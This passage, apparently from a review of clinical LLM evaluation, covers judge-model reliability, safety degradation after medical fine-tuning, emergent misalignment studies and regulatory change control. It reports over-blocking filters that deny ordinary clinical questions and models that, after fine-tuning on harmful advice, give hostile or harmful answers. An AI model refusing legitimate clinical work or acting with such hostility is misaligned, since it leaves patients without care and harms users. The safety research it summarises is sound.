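Most of these results depend on one language model grading another. Judges do well when comparing answers of clearly different quality. In MEGA-CDP, the judge-based measure agreed with people's choices between two decision flows 90% of the time, as often as the two human annotators agreed with each other. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used three judges whose rankings of the models were nearly identical, and none favoured its own model's diagnoses. Individual scores were less stable, and for some cases repeated runs split evenly between a 3 and a 4.

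Language models used as judges are less reliable on the criteria that matter most for safety. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* compared four such judges with human experts. The consistency of the judges' rankings was between 0.73 and 0.91 for empathy and helpfulness, but between 0.26 and 0.73 for safety and relevance, where agreement on the actual scores was only 0.12 to 0.28. Psychiatrists also disagree most about suicide and self-harm, so a judge can't simply learn the right answer from them.

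Judges can also be too lenient. In Tan and colleagues' benchmark, the judge's kappa with clinicians ranged from 0.62 to 0.84 across tasks. When a guideline recommended the drug tebentafusp, the judge accepted a reply that mentioned only "immunotherapy". A judge like this might accept "Have you had mood problems before?" as a question about mania.

Model judges are therefore reliable enough to compare two versions of a model under the same conditions, as Jiang and colleagues did, but their absolute scores are not reliable enough to declare a model safe. Clinicians should check a sample of the judges' decisions, including every case that involves suicide risk or a missed exclusion criterion.

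### Safety lost in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a general-purpose chat model can make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests, even when the training data are harmless. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary medical exam questions, after which 33% to 38% of harmful requests succeeded on three safety tests. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) compared medical models with the Qwen3 models they were built on. The medical models had lower safety scores, with 4.50 compared to 5.60 for the 8-billion-parameter version and 4.85 compared to 6.40 for the 32-billion-parameter version.

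How much safety a model loses in medical fine-tuning depends on how it is trained. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested published models on 1,100 dangerous medical queries. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them. Three medical models from the same family had rates of 4.8%, 23.9% and, for UltraMedical, 61.2%. However, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base model. The two studies used different tasks, so a clinic can't assume that a result from one safety test will hold in another.

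*Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (2025) reports that preference training made four models better at refusing risky healthcare requests. Supervised fine-tuning could probably produce some of the same improvement if the training set included examples of patients in crisis and of requests the model should refuse.

Filters that block dangerous messages are a poor substitute for safe and useful replies in psychiatry. In tests by Li, Sun and colleagues, one filter caught 98.6% of dangerous queries but also blocked 7.4% of ordinary clinical questions. With the filter in place, Llama's score for safe and useful replies fell from 96.2 to 1.3, because the user got a block instead of advice. A patient who mentions an overdose needs an urgent referral, so blocking the message would itself be a serious failure.

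Training a model on wrong medical advice can also make its answers harmful outside medicine. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on harmful medical advice. Up to 40% of the models' answers to questions unrelated to medicine were then harmful or hostile. OpenAI researchers reported similar effects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and largely reversed them with further training on a few hundred harmless examples.

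Those models learned from data full of bad advice, so a few mistakes in a clinic's reference answers are unlikely to have the same effect. The risk is greater if developers accidentally train on rejected answers, for example by reversing the labels in a preference file. Testing the model on general questions after each training run would catch this with little effort.

### When the criteria change

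Updating a fine-tuned model after a revision to diagnostic criteria can take a lot of work. For example, DSM-5 dropped the bereavement exclusion. To remove it from a model, developers would have to find every case in which it affected the answer and correct the reference answer. In preference data, they would have to swap some of the chosen and rejected answers. With computed rewards, they would not need to relabel cases by hand, but they would still have to retrain the model. They would then need to repeat the tests of calibration, omissions and refusals, since retraining can change behaviour unrelated to bereavement.

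Criteria in a prompt or a program are much quicker to edit than criteria learned through fine-tuning, but the clinic still has to test the result, because a model may not follow the new text. MEGA-CDP shows how often models depart from a guideline even when it is included in their input.

A test of whether a model follows a new edition of diagnostic criteria should concentrate on the criteria that changed. Tan and colleagues looked at 20 cases in which GPT-4o seemed to follow guidelines published after its release. Some recommendations had carried over from earlier editions, and others were common sense or matched older advice. A model that applies outdated criteria could therefore score well on a test covering a whole new edition of the DSM and still fail on every revised criterion.

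In the United States, software that diagnoses patients directly is generally a medical device, and its manufacturer needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The Food and Drug Administration allows an exception for changes covered by a predetermined change control plan, under guidance on AI devices that it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

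The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. But if the system continues to learn, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The EU's separate rules for medical devices also apply.

These rules depend on how a change affects the device, so editing a prompt is not automatically exempt. Changing the symptom threshold for depression could alter thousands of diagnoses, whether the threshold is in the weights, the prompt or a program. A manufacturer could plan for such revisions by specifying in advance which criteria may change and which tests the new version must pass. This plan would be easier to write and check for a rule kept outside the weights, because the manufacturer can show exactly what changed. Adding a new disorder would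 probably require a new submission, since it would extend the intended use.
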